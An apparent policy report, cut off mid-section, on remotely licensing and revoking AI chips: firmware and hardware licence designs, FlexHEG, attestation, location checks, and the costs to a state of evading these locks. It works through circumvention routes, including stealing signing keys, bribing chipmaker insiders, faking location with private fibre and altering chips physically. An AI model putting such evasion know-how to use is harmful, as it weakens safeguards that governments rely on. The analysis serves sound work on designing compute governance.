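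Longer licences also suit some versions of the hardware. Petrie describes blocks that use a permanent counter instead of random numbers, and each would need about 2,000 one-time bits to accept daily licences for five years. In another version, which uses no cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence reveals 50 of them to prove that it is genuine. Petrie proposes monthly licences for these blocks, so that about 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. Sixty of those would be monthly renewals, and the rest would allow for restarts. A chip needs a new licence every time it powers on, so one that restarted often would use up its secret early.

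For an honest operator, the two main designs differ most when a chip restarts. A chip with firmware licences in reserve can restart without contacting anybody, but one that depends on nonces must contact the authority first. If a storm cut both the power and the network to a data centre, its nonce-dependent chips would stay idle after the power returned until someone could reach the authority. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies. The longer licences would help a data centre that lost only its network, but one that had also lost power would need the emergency route. Routine faults would also need attention at all hours. At the rate Meta reported, a 10,000-chip cluster has about three interruptions a day, and any that involved switching a server off would require new licences for its eight chips.

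Some honest operators isolate their data centres to protect valuable models from theft. Firmware licences only have to be sent into the data centre, but a scheme that uses nonces also has to send data out. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip and concedes that operators might worry about what else could leave with it. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes at each renewal.

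### FlexHEG: changing the rules after sale

With both of Petrie's designs, a chip either runs or stops. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general system called flexHEG. It would put a GPU and a separate secure processor inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Everything going into or out of the GPU would pass through this processor, which could inspect and block it.

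The rules would be part of the secure processor's firmware, so the authority could change them after the chip was sold. The rules could cap the total computation in a training run or the number of chips that work together. They could also require a licence only for jobs above a certain size, so that a laboratory would need one to train a large model but a hospital would never need one to run a small model.

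Each FlexHEG licence would also specify a minimum firmware version. The secure processor would stop the GPU if its firmware was older than that or if it had gone too long without a licence. An owner who refused an update containing a new rule could therefore keep using the GPU only until the next licence was due. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between updates and say that the authority should be able to shorten or lengthen it. But shortening it would also require an update, and a state that expected a crisis could decline that update and keep whatever remained of its three months.

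The secure processor would measure calendar time with a battery-powered clock. Petrie and colleagues warn that if it used a cycle counter instead, an owner could secretly leave a chip unused to save up running time, and they suggest usage reports as a safeguard. With a clock, leaving the chip idle in January would not give the state extra time in April. After a refusal, the chip could keep running only until the latest deadline the authority had already granted, whether or not the state had used it before then.

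FlexHEG licences could reach an isolated data centre through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. The operator could then receive licences every day without opening a route for its secrets to leave. Petrie's block design could not work this way, because the authority has to receive a nonce before it can sign anything. An authority that wants frequent renewals at isolated sites therefore has to choose between one-way delivery and the protection nonces offer against stockpiling.

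Requiring regular updates could allow the authority to impose ever harsher rules. To reassure buyers, Petrie and colleagues suggest that only a group of agreed parties acting together could sign an update, and that every chip could return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might do no more than limit the size of a cluster. A state that was refused an update could then keep using its chips under those rules. If the limit were 100 chips, a cluster of 10,000 would become 100 separate clusters, which could still run many models for users but couldn't combine to train a large one. An authority that wanted a complete stop would have to leave the fallback out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a three-part report from 2025, treats enforcement at someone's discretion as a possible supplement to its main kinds of agreement, which rely on verification or on rules built into the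 chips.

FlexHEG would be harder to build than licensing firmware. Companies such as IBM already sell tamper-detecting enclosures for small security processors, but a GPU gives off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would reach 62°C with the outside at 20°C, so they also consider liquid cooling inside the enclosure. Encrypting all the traffic between chips would take around 3 per cent of an H100's computing power unless Nvidia added special circuits for it.

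### What exists in late 2026

Many of the components are already in use, including the H100's firmware checks and attestation. Intel also sells licences, through Intel On Demand, that unlock certain functions of its chips. This shows that a chipmaker can run a licensing service for paying customers. It is much weaker evidence that licensing would constrain a hostile state, since a company caught breaking Intel's lock could face a lawsuit, which a state that had taken over a data centre would have little reason to fear.

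There is much less evidence for the complete designs. Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for the firmware design would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. Petrie also thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021, because it wouldn't need to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing. More than two years later, no chipmaker appears to have announced licensing firmware of this kind.

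In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build and test a FlexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements, so a successful test would show that the rules could run on real hardware, but not how long the enclosure could withstand a determined attacker.

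Later proposals still treat the hardware as something that needs to be developed. CNAS (2024) urged the American government to fund the research and to promise chipmakers that new export restrictions would not apply to hardware with agreed security features. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) included operating licences in a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide, but acknowledged that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, were not yet ready to deploy.

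In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Petrie estimated that building a hardware-based version into new chips would take two to four years. If a chipmaker started in late 2026, the first such chips would go on sale between late 2028 and late 2030 by Petrie's estimate. Any state whose imports stopped before then would have none of them.

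## Can others refuse to deal with a revoked chip?

They can, and this kind of revocation doesn't require new hardware. An H100 can already prove its identity to an outside party, so a company that requires this proof can refuse to deal with a revoked chip today. The refusal hurts the state only if it wanted something from that company, such as money, a model or a software update.

### One check from start to finish

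Suppose a Swiss drug company wants to rent GPUs from a data centre abroad and send them confidential patient records. Before sending the records, the company's verifier software generates a nonce and sends it to the rented server. The GPU's driver, the program through which the server controls the chip, passes the nonce to the chip and collects a signed report of the firmware the chip is running. The report includes the nonce, so the data centre cannot substitute a report it recorded earlier from another, unrevoked chip.

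In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum writes that the verifier next checks the chip's certificates and whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, then the report's signature, then the measurements. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, separate Nvidia services provide the reference values and the revocation status, and a third can do the whole check for a customer and return a signed result.

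The revocation answer also has to be recent. Otherwise, someone who controlled the connection to Nvidia could supply an answer from before the revocation. The verifier can prevent this by sending Nvidia a second nonce and checking that the answer contains it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists this comparison among the results of a check, but Nvidia's *API Documentation* treats the nonce as optional and omits it from the sample query. The omission matters most when the customer runs the verifier on the rented server, because the data centre then carries all the verifier's traffic.

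If Nvidia has revoked a device's certificate, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. This is only advice, so the drug company has to set up its own software to withhold the records when the check fails, and decide what happens when no answer arrives. Intel runs a verification service that forwards GPU reports to Nvidia, and it issues no approval if Nvidia's service is down. Under that rule a state gains nothing by blocking the query, but honest customers can't get approval during an Nvidia outage. Since Intel relies on Nvidia's verdict, an authority that can direct Nvidia can also influence the checks that Intel's customers rely on.

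### Foreign customers

A customer who checks a chip doesn't have to trust its paperwork. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China, using documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. A front company could show a customer similar documents, but it couldn't change the key inside a chip. If the authority had learned of such servers and revoked their keys, a customer who demanded attestation would see that the keys were revoked, whatever the company renting out the servers called itself.

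A customer who rents an ordinary server without demanding attestation would not notice that its chip had been revoked. The authority could require companies under its own laws to check, and its allies might do the same, but it has little influence over a customer in a neutral country who is attracted by the price. The state can order its own companies not to check. When a foreign customer does leave, the state loses the rental income but still has the chip.

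A state may depend much more on computing it rents from foreign providers. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, and discusses the new American rule that caps how much Chinese firms can rent. The authority could ask those providers to drop any company that used revoked chips at home. That would put far more at stake than lost rent, but the authority would need evidence of who was using the chips, and a company could hide its use by keeping them offline.

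### Owners of closed models

A company with a closed model usually keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in data centres it controls and sells access over the internet. If it let a customer run the model elsewhere, it could send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a chip that passed attestation. The chip would decrypt the weights in its protected memory, where the customer couldn't read them. A revoked chip wouldn't receive the key, so the customer couldn't run the model on it.

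The owner could also take the model away later. If the key expired every day and disappeared whenever the chip lost power, the model would stop within a day of a revocation, although the chip would still work. Each key would in effect be an operating licence for the model. But if the state extracted the weights once while it had a valid key, it could keep the model for good.

How much the state loses depends on which other models it can run. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of AI tests, and says that most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. A state cut off from closed American models could run one of these on its revoked chips. The gap might matter a great deal for writing cyberattacks but hardly at all for translating documents. Few companies would send the weights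 of their closed models to a hostile state anyway, so revocation would often not change which models the state could get.

### Software and firmware servers

A chipmaker could require attestation before letting anyone download a driver or new firmware. This would be stricter than Nvidia's block in Russia, because a virtual private network can't change a chip's key.

The chipmaker could encrypt each copy of an update for a single chip, so that customers with unrevoked chips couldn't usefully share their downloads. It would then have to prepare a separate copy for every chip it supported, and each chip would need a way to decrypt its own copy. Even with this measure, the state would lose only the updates.

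### Chips that reject other chips

Because a large training run depends on constant traffic between chips, a designer could build the refusal to deal with revoked chips into the links between them. In 2024, Kulp's group at RAND proposed a "fixed set", in which chips can exchange data at high speed with one another but not with chips outside the set. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the links. When two chips connected, each could send the other a nonce, check the signed reply and agree on an encryption key. A chip that failed the check would receive only scrambled data. The encryption could also limit the size of a cluster and protect a model's weights from anyone tapping the cables.

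Some of the parts needed to refuse a revoked chip exist. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, several of the company's recent network cards can attest to their identity and firmware, as can the newest switches for NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. An operator can use this attestation to check the equipment, but it doesn't make GPUs reject one another.

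With this design, the machine that must refuse a revoked chip is in the state's own building. The state can't order a chip to skip a check built into its circuits, but it controls what information reaches the chip. Suppose a state has 8,000 lawfully bought chips and 2,000 smuggled ones, and the authority revokes the smuggled ones. If the state keeps the new revocation list out of the building, all 10,000 continue to work together. If the lawful chips do receive the new list, perhaps in a firmware update, they will reject the smuggled ones, but the state can then run those 2,000 as a separate cluster using the old list.

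The designer could make each chip close its fast links unless it had a recent revocation list, in effect an operating licence for networking. An isolated cluster of 10,000 chips would then become 10,000 separate chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The state could compress the model to half a byte per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, and run a copy on every chip with some loss of quality, but it couldn't train a large model. The designer would also have to restrict the slower route through each server's ordinary processor, or engineers could send the data that way.

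Like Petrie's security blocks, such links would require new chips. If the manufacturer chooses the members of a fixed set before sale, there is no list to go out of date, but the authority can't tighten the limit when relations break down.

### Finding out where a chip is

Revoking smuggled chips depends on finding them, and one way to find them is to time the attestation check. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged this the most promising approach in 2024. A trusted computer at a known place, called the landmark, sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes.

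Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or 200 in optical fibre. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further from the landmark, in kilometres, than

d = 300 × t / 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out China, since even the island of Hainan in the far south is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away. It might be in China or on a slow connection in Singapore's neighbour Malaysia, so a slow reply can't prove that it is in China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

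An operator can always make a chip seem farther away by adding delay. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that private fibre could also make a chip seem nearer. This would work against a verifier that assumed ordinary internet speeds. If the verifier in Singapore accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan with a direct cable would pass, because light needs only about 20 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre. Someone who took control of the landmark could falsify the measurements.

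According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the method in practice usually shows only which country a chip is in, though a landmark very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. The landmark can itself be a guarded chip. The paper also describes a chip that would calculate its own position and reveal only that it was in a permitted area, which would protect the owner's privacy.

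*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the principle on a rented cloud GPU. The researchers timed signals to it from stations with published positions and used the times to draw a disc around each station. The machine had to be where all the discs overlapped. It didn't answer pings, the short messages used to time a connection, so they timed connections to one of its open ports instead. The discs were too large because signals take indirect routes and wait in queues. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many stations close to countries with a high risk of smuggling, which would shorten the routes.

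A demonstration on H100s has also succeeded, though Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. They estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways to verify a chip's location and rated pings and physical inspections as the two best. It found pings more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections.

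Inspectors who do not demand attestation can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China and show inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. A replica cannot sign a nonce, so demanding attestation from a few machines would have exposed the replicas.

CSET's recommendation works only if the holder admits inspectors or keeps the chips connected, and a noncooperative state can refuse to do either. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described Nvidia's location tool as optional software that the data centre's operator installs. Reuters reported that Google already tracks AI chips across its data centres, but Google owns the chips and the buildings. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal to allow more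 exports of chips with security features, excludes China and Russia because they might circumvent those features.

### What silence shows

An isolated chip sends no reply, so the authority cannot tell from the chip alone why it is silent. The chip could be in a smuggler's warehouse, a broken server or a lawful data centre that stays offline to protect its models. For such data centres, the proposed Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill.

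Hardware failure is a less likely explanation when many chips stop replying together than when one does. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which an American research centre physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs each year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop replying each year because of ordinary failure. If 5,000 chips belonging to one buyer stopped replying in the same week, failure would be an unlikely explanation.

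The authority could respond by revoking the 5,000 keys and refusing to sell the buyer any more chips. It could do much more if the chips also needed operating licences, because it could demand a location reply before signing each renewal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes adding a secure location processor to existing chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It estimates that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. A state that already held the chips would have to hand them over to have this done.

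All of these checks assume that the device key has not left the chip. If a state copied the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer them in place of a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by their hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

### Two states with the same chips

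Suppose two states have 10,000 H100s each, and the authority revokes all of them on the same day.

The first state isolates its chips and uses them only for its own models. No outsider ever requests an attestation, so it loses nothing.

The second state uses 6,000 chips itself and rents 4,000 to foreign companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the rentals bring in about $70 million a year. If half of the rented chips serve customers who demand attestation, those customers leave at the next check and the state loses about $35 million a year. It could offer a discount to customers who don't check. If the authority's allies made their companies check, the loss might approach the full $70 million.

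A data-centre company with large debts might not survive that. A state that had built almost all its data centres to sell computing abroad might offer concessions to get its customers back. But a government that cared more about its own AI could move the first 2,000 vacated chips to its own models. It would then have 8,000 chips working on them, a third more than before the revocation.

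## Can a state keep the chips running without permission?

A state that disconnects its chips can ignore revocation lists and do without foreign customers, but its operating licences will still expire. To keep computing after that, it has to forge licences, steal the means of making them, or alter the chips so that they no longer need any. No chipmaker is known to sell an AI chip that halts without a licence, so nobody can say from experience how hard this would be. The evidence is mostly designers' assessments of their own designs, so it matters which attackers they were designing against.

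### Who the designers expect to attack

Petrie's 2025 design, with its thousands of security blocks, is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It mainly guards against a well-funded group outside government, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion and expert engineers that wants to unlock chips without being noticed. Petrie also considers a state that physically holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them, but calls this the "ambitious" case. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, so a design that stops the clandestine project could still fail against a state.

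How much an attacker can do also depends on whether it has to hide. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a company evading its own country's rules can confide in only a few employees, since any of them might report it. Their example is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of people. They think a state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands. The second state could also advertise for engineers and set up a production line.

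### Isolation gives the state time

A state needs only control of the building to isolate the chips. If the chips have a deadman's switch, isolation doesn't let them run any longer than their usage allowance and stored licences already permit, but it does let engineers try to bypass the lock unobserved.

A state can start working on a way around the lock before it is refused new licences. Suppose it receives its chips in 2029, needs two years to bypass the lock, and breaks with the authority at the start of 2032 with 90 days of licences left. If its engineers began work only then, the chips would stand idle from about April 2032 until the end of 2033. If they had begun in 2029 with a few dozen chips, they would have finished before the break, and the chips would keep running despite the refusal.

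A state can still benefit from breaking the lock after its chips have stopped, because a chip that halts for lack of a licence is undamaged and can be stored until somebody finds a flaw. Petrie (2024) warns in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that, under the firmware design, if the chipmaker releases a version with a flaw, anyone who never installs a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely. An isolated state can refuse every update that would fix it. However, the chips lose value in storage as newer ones overtake them.

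### What a stolen key gives

Several different secrets protect a licensing scheme, and a state would gain very different things from each of them.

| Secret | Normal holder | What a state could do with it | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device key | One chip | Sign false attestations in that chip's name | One chip's identity |
| A shared secret, in designs that use them | One security block and the authority | Make licences for that block | One block among thousands on a chip |
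| The licence-signing key | The authority | Make unlimited licences | Every chip with the matching public key |
| The firmware-signing key | The chipmaker | Sign firmware that has no licence check | Every chip whose lock is in its firmware |

A state that read everything stored on a chip, including its device key, still could not forge a licence, because the only authority key on the chip is the public one, which checks signatures but cannot create them.

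A state could still gain from stealing a chip's device key. It could use the key to impersonate that chip to a model owner, receive the decryption key for a model and copy the weights. Petrie and Aarne mention that somebody has broken an older IBM security processor, a type of chip built to protect keys, so attackers can sometimes succeed. Petrie and Aarne also note that one compromised device may be enough to steal data, while evading a licensing scheme might mean altering thousands or millions of devices.

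A computer that used a stolen key to pass location checks might also trick the authority into issuing real licences, which a smuggler could forward to the chip abroad. This works only if the authority believes the chip belongs to an approved owner. Once the authority refuses licences to a whole state, the trick no longer helps with any chip it knows that state has. The trick also requires extracting a key from each chip, and the authority can revoke a key if it sees two devices using it.

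Some of Petrie's alternative blocks share a secret with the authority. Petrie recommends including them in case somebody, perhaps with a quantum computer, learns to forge ordinary signatures. Each block would have its own secret, so reading one would unlock only that block. For the version that uses no cryptography, Petrie calculates that after five years of licences, forging another would take around 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one guess a second. Each licence lasts a month, so a year of guessing would keep the block running for one month.

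### Signing keys and insiders

To steal the authority's signing key, a state needs a spy, a successful computer intrusion or an official it can bribe or threaten. A single theft could unlock every chip that accepts the key without any work on the chips themselves, and signing each additional licence would take almost no effort.

The chipmaker's firmware-signing key would be equally useful against the 2024 firmware design, because the state could use it to sign a version without the licence check. Petrie adds that the state might instead persuade an employee of the chipmaker to create such a version or hide a back door in the official one. Neither method would remove the check in Petrie's 2025 blocks, because that check does not depend on firmware.

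The authority could do little after a theft. With the firmware design, it could publish an update containing a new public key, but the state would not install it. With the hardware design, it could not change the key at all. It might not even learn of the theft, since the state could make its own licences in private. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat, and 10,000 H100s running at 700 watts each give off 7 megawatts. But the image would not show how the state had unlocked its chips, or whether they were the revoked ones.

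Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the authority uses 20 keys for a million chips, or one for every 50,000. If a state's 10,000 chips came evenly from all the batches, one stolen key would unlock 500 of them. If the state had bought them in one large order, they might belong to a single batch, and one key would unlock all 10,000. The keys also need separate guardians, because a thief who broke into a vault holding all 20 could steal every key.

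Requiring several signatures on each licence helps more. Petrie suggests that chips could require approval from some fraction of a group of regulators, such as two-thirds. If a state has a one-in-ten chance of stealing any particular regulator's key, and each attempt is independent, a scheme with one key fails 10 per cent of the time. With three regulators, the scheme fails 2.8 per cent of the time if any two signatures are enough, and 0.1 per cent if all three are needed. But requiring all three lets any one regulator stop every honest customer's licences by objecting or going offline. The advantage of several signatures would be smaller if the regulators all bought the same key-storage equipment, since one flaw could expose all their keys.

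If a group of governments controls licensing, a state also has a way around a refusal that doesn't require theft. If two of three members can approve a licence, a state with two allies in the group can ask them to sign.

### Altering the chips one at a time

The state's remaining option is to change the hardware so that the lock no longer works. It already has the chips, but it also needs laboratories with the equipment that chipmakers use to find manufacturing faults. O'Gara and colleagues say that some of this equipment is becoming cheaper and easier to obtain, although chips are becoming more complicated to attack.

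The firmware design offers the least resistance. Petrie admits that it is vulnerable to physical attack without additional hardware protection, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design uses thousands of blocks to make repetition even harder, since a small mistake on any of them could damage the useful circuits beside it.

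This protection depends heavily on how precise the state's tools are. As a rough example, suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the state must disable 5,000, and one slip ruins the chip. If each alteration works 99.9 per cent of the time, all 5,000 succeed on about 0.7 per cent of chips (0.999^5,000). At 99.99 per cent, they succeed on about 61 per cent. Precision would matter less if the chip could work around a few damaged circuits.

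Time is another limit. At one minute per alteration, a chip would take about three and a half days, so a hundred machines running continuously would need nearly a year to alter 10,000 chips.

Ansari accepts that states can alter and probe individual chips but considers doing this to thousands economically implausible. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's blocks are as strong as they look. The blocks are so small that they may have little room for the protections that smart cards and payment terminals use against attackers who monitor or disturb a circuit. Designers could enlarge the blocks without using much of the chip, but they would have to redesign and test them, and nobody has published results from doing so.

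Petrie and Aarne are less confident that physical attacks will stay small. They think an openly defiant state could systematically disable the locks on many chips, and that the number would depend on how often the process worked, how much equipment the state had, and how much time and money each chip took. None of these quantities is public.

### Flaws that work on every chip

A state would much rather find one mistake that all its chips share. If the designers left a route through the chip that no security block controlled, its engineers could write software that used only that route and copy the software to every machine. Petrie proposes auditing the finished layout to make sure that several security blocks control each route.

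A manufacturer could encrypt essential firmware with a key that the chip derives from tiny physical irregularities in its protective enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change the irregularities, so the chip could no longer decrypt the firmware and would not start. But this can create a different kind of shared weakness, because Petrie and Aarne warn that the state would need only one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the chipmaker, to restart all its opened chips.

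A state could also tamper with the chips before they reach it. Ansari considers this the more serious danger from governments, because a back door added during design, at the foundry or in packaging would appear in an entire production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from design through manufacture and recommend combining several countermeasures, because they found that no single one gave enough protection. Under a treaty, the states subject to the lock might help to design it, and Petrie and Aarne observe that such a state could try to introduce a subtle weakness that only it knew how to use.

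Petrie and colleagues note that if the lock is a separate secure processor, somebody could also divert AI chips from the supply chain before the processor is fitted. Those chips would never need permission to run. Building the lock into the AI chip avoids this, as does designing the chip to work only with one particular secure processor.

### What unlocking would cost

Whether unlocking makes economic sense depends on how many chips the state has. Let F be the cost of finding a method, which the state pays once, and c the cost of applying it to each chip. For N chips, the cost per chip is

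F/N + c

The table uses illustrative values of $500 million for F and $5,000 for c, because no one has published an estimate of either.

| Chips unlocked | Total cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $505 million | $505,000 |
| 10,000 | $550 million | $55,000 |
| 20,000 | $600 million | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5.5 billion | $5,500 |

If a new data-centre GPU costs $30,000, roughly what an H100 has sold for, a state with 10,000 locked chips would pay almost twice as much to unlock them as to replace them. The costs are equal at 20,000 chips, and at 100,000 unlocking costs a third as much as replacement. At a rent of $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $17,500 a year. The state would therefore take seven months to recover the cost of unlocking if it had 100,000 chips ($10,000 each), and more than three years if it had 10,000 ($55,000 each).

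With these inputs, the billion dollars available to the clandestine project in Petrie's threat model would pay for 100,000 chips, ten times the number the design is supposed to protect. The design would meet its goal only if the real costs were much higher. If F stayed at $500 million, c would have to exceed $50,000 to keep a billion-dollar project below 10,000 chips.

The price of a new chip is a fair comparison only if the state can buy one at that price. A state under an embargo may have to pay smugglers a premium or accept weaker domestic chips, so it could rationally spend $55,000 to unlock an H100 that costs $30,000 elsewhere. It also doesn't need to make a profit, so a government that wanted 10,000 chips for military work might consider $550 million affordable. It could spend less by using laboratories it had already built for its own chip industry.

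Failures raise the cost of each working chip. If the method ruined half the chips, 100,000 locked chips would yield 50,000 working ones at $20,000 each, and 10,000 would yield 5,000 at $110,000 each. But the state loses little by trying, since a permanently halted chip is worth only its spare parts.

Putting thousands of blocks in each chip raises c. If c alone exceeds the price of a replacement, unlocking never becomes cheaper than buying, however many chips the state has. Varying the design raises F or reduces the number of chips that share its cost. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying it from chip to chip so that a successful attack would work on only a fraction of them. If 100,000 chips were divided equally among five designs, and each design needed its own $500 million of research, the cost of unlocking would rise from $10,000 to $30,000 per chip, though the state could still choose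 to unlock only the easiest design. Petrie would put several kinds of block in every chip, which could force the state to defeat more than one kind to get any chip working.

O'Gara and colleagues add that frequent new chip generations help, because each one can correct earlier flaws and make attackers start over. This protects future exports but not the chips the state already has. Once the state has paid F for those, it can unlock any more it acquires of the same design for c alone.

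### Chips that disable themselves

A chipmaker can also design the chip to react when someone tries to open it, for example by deleting its keys. O'Gara and colleagues call such a device "tamper-respondent" and reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skills and money to defeat.

Many proposed enclosures surround the chip with a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or moving the mesh changes its electrical properties, and sensors inside detect the change. Petrie and colleagues propose adding a battery to keep the sensors working when the chip is unplugged, and triggering the tamper response if the battery also fails.

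A chip's response to tampering matters more than the sensors that detect it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a response that always deletes the chip's secrets, including the key for signing claims, with permanently disabling the chip as an option. Losing the secrets would hurt a state that wanted to keep making signed claims to foreigners, but an isolated state wouldn't need them, and if the chip still worked, the state's engineers could keep trying to remove the lock. Disabling the chip is therefore essential against such a state, and Petrie and Aarne say it must happen before the attacker can bypass the lock. One method they describe is to release a stored electrical charge that burns out critical circuits.

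The authority could not use the tamper response as a remote kill switch. The design keeps the response separate from the secure processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which protects honest owners from both hackers and the authority. Only interference with the enclosure should set it off.

False alarms would be expensive and would interrupt training. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the owner of 10,000 chips would lose ten, worth about $300,000 at the price assumed above. At one in a hundred, the annual loss would be about $3 million. Designers can make the sensors less sensitive, but that also makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid triggering them.

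Larger enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, but they lower the cost per chip of an attack. Suppose it costs $360,000 to breach one enclosure without triggering its tamper response. If each enclosure holds a single chip, no state would pay that much while it could buy a replacement. If each holds a rack of 72 chips, the cost is $5,000 per chip.

Petrie and Aarne report that IBM and the company Private Machines sell four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American government's security standard for cryptographic equipment, and that nobody has publicly broken them. These are small security processors, so their record may not carry over to GPUs. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate.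 That cost is the c in the formula, so the case for tamper response against a state depends on a number nobody has measured.

Chips that self-destruct would do little to discourage research. A state that destroyed 1,000 chips while learning would lose $30 million of hardware, or 6 per cent of the $500 million assumed for F.

### Why broken seals matter less to an open adversary

Some researchers would accept tamper-evident chips, which let an inspector quickly see that an attack has happened but do not stop it. These chips should be easier to build because they probably don't need a battery or a way to destroy themselves. CNAS recommends them as an early step where occasional inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow in later generations.

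Ansari prefers tamper evidence to tamper-proofing because of how each kind of attacker works. Commercial evaders mostly attack software and firmware, and well-funded groups outside government can attack some chips physically. For both, the lock only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. States can defeat the lock on a single chip, but Ansari thinks they can't do this to thousands. Seals, inspections and a register of chips would therefore expose any attack large enough to matter.

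Random sampling makes tamper-evident seals a persuasive deterrent for a state that still admits inspectors. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and has secretly altered 500. Inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.95^60). If the seals reveal only half the alterations, the chance is still 78 per cent. A state that wanted to stay in the agreement would be taking a serious risk by altering its chips.

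The argument for imperfect security assumes that the state wants to hide its violations. Petrie and Aarne support it by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. The example weakens their case, since the treaty has no routine inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Even good inspections can only reveal a violation, and some government must then impose a penalty that the violator cares about. A state that has openly left the agreement has already accepted the penalties, including the refusal of further licences.

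Seals would not reliably reveal preparations for an open break either, because the state needs only a few chips to develop its method. If it altered ten of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 6 per cent chance of including one. The state might also report the ten as lost. Once the method worked, the state could expel the inspectors and use it on the rest.

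## What happened when exporters cut off equipment already in another country's hands?

Nobody has openly tried to stop a state's AI chips from running, so the closest evidence comes from other equipment whose supplier, or the supplier's government, turned against the holder. Occasionally somebody switched the equipment off. More often the supplier stopped providing something the equipment used, such as a satellite signal or spare parts. Press reports describe a way to disable the machines that make advanced chips, but nobody has used it.

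### Harvesters that would not start

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, emptied a John Deere dealership of 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. Some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they could not turn on the harvesters, which had been locked remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment reports that the dealer, Agrotek, locked them.

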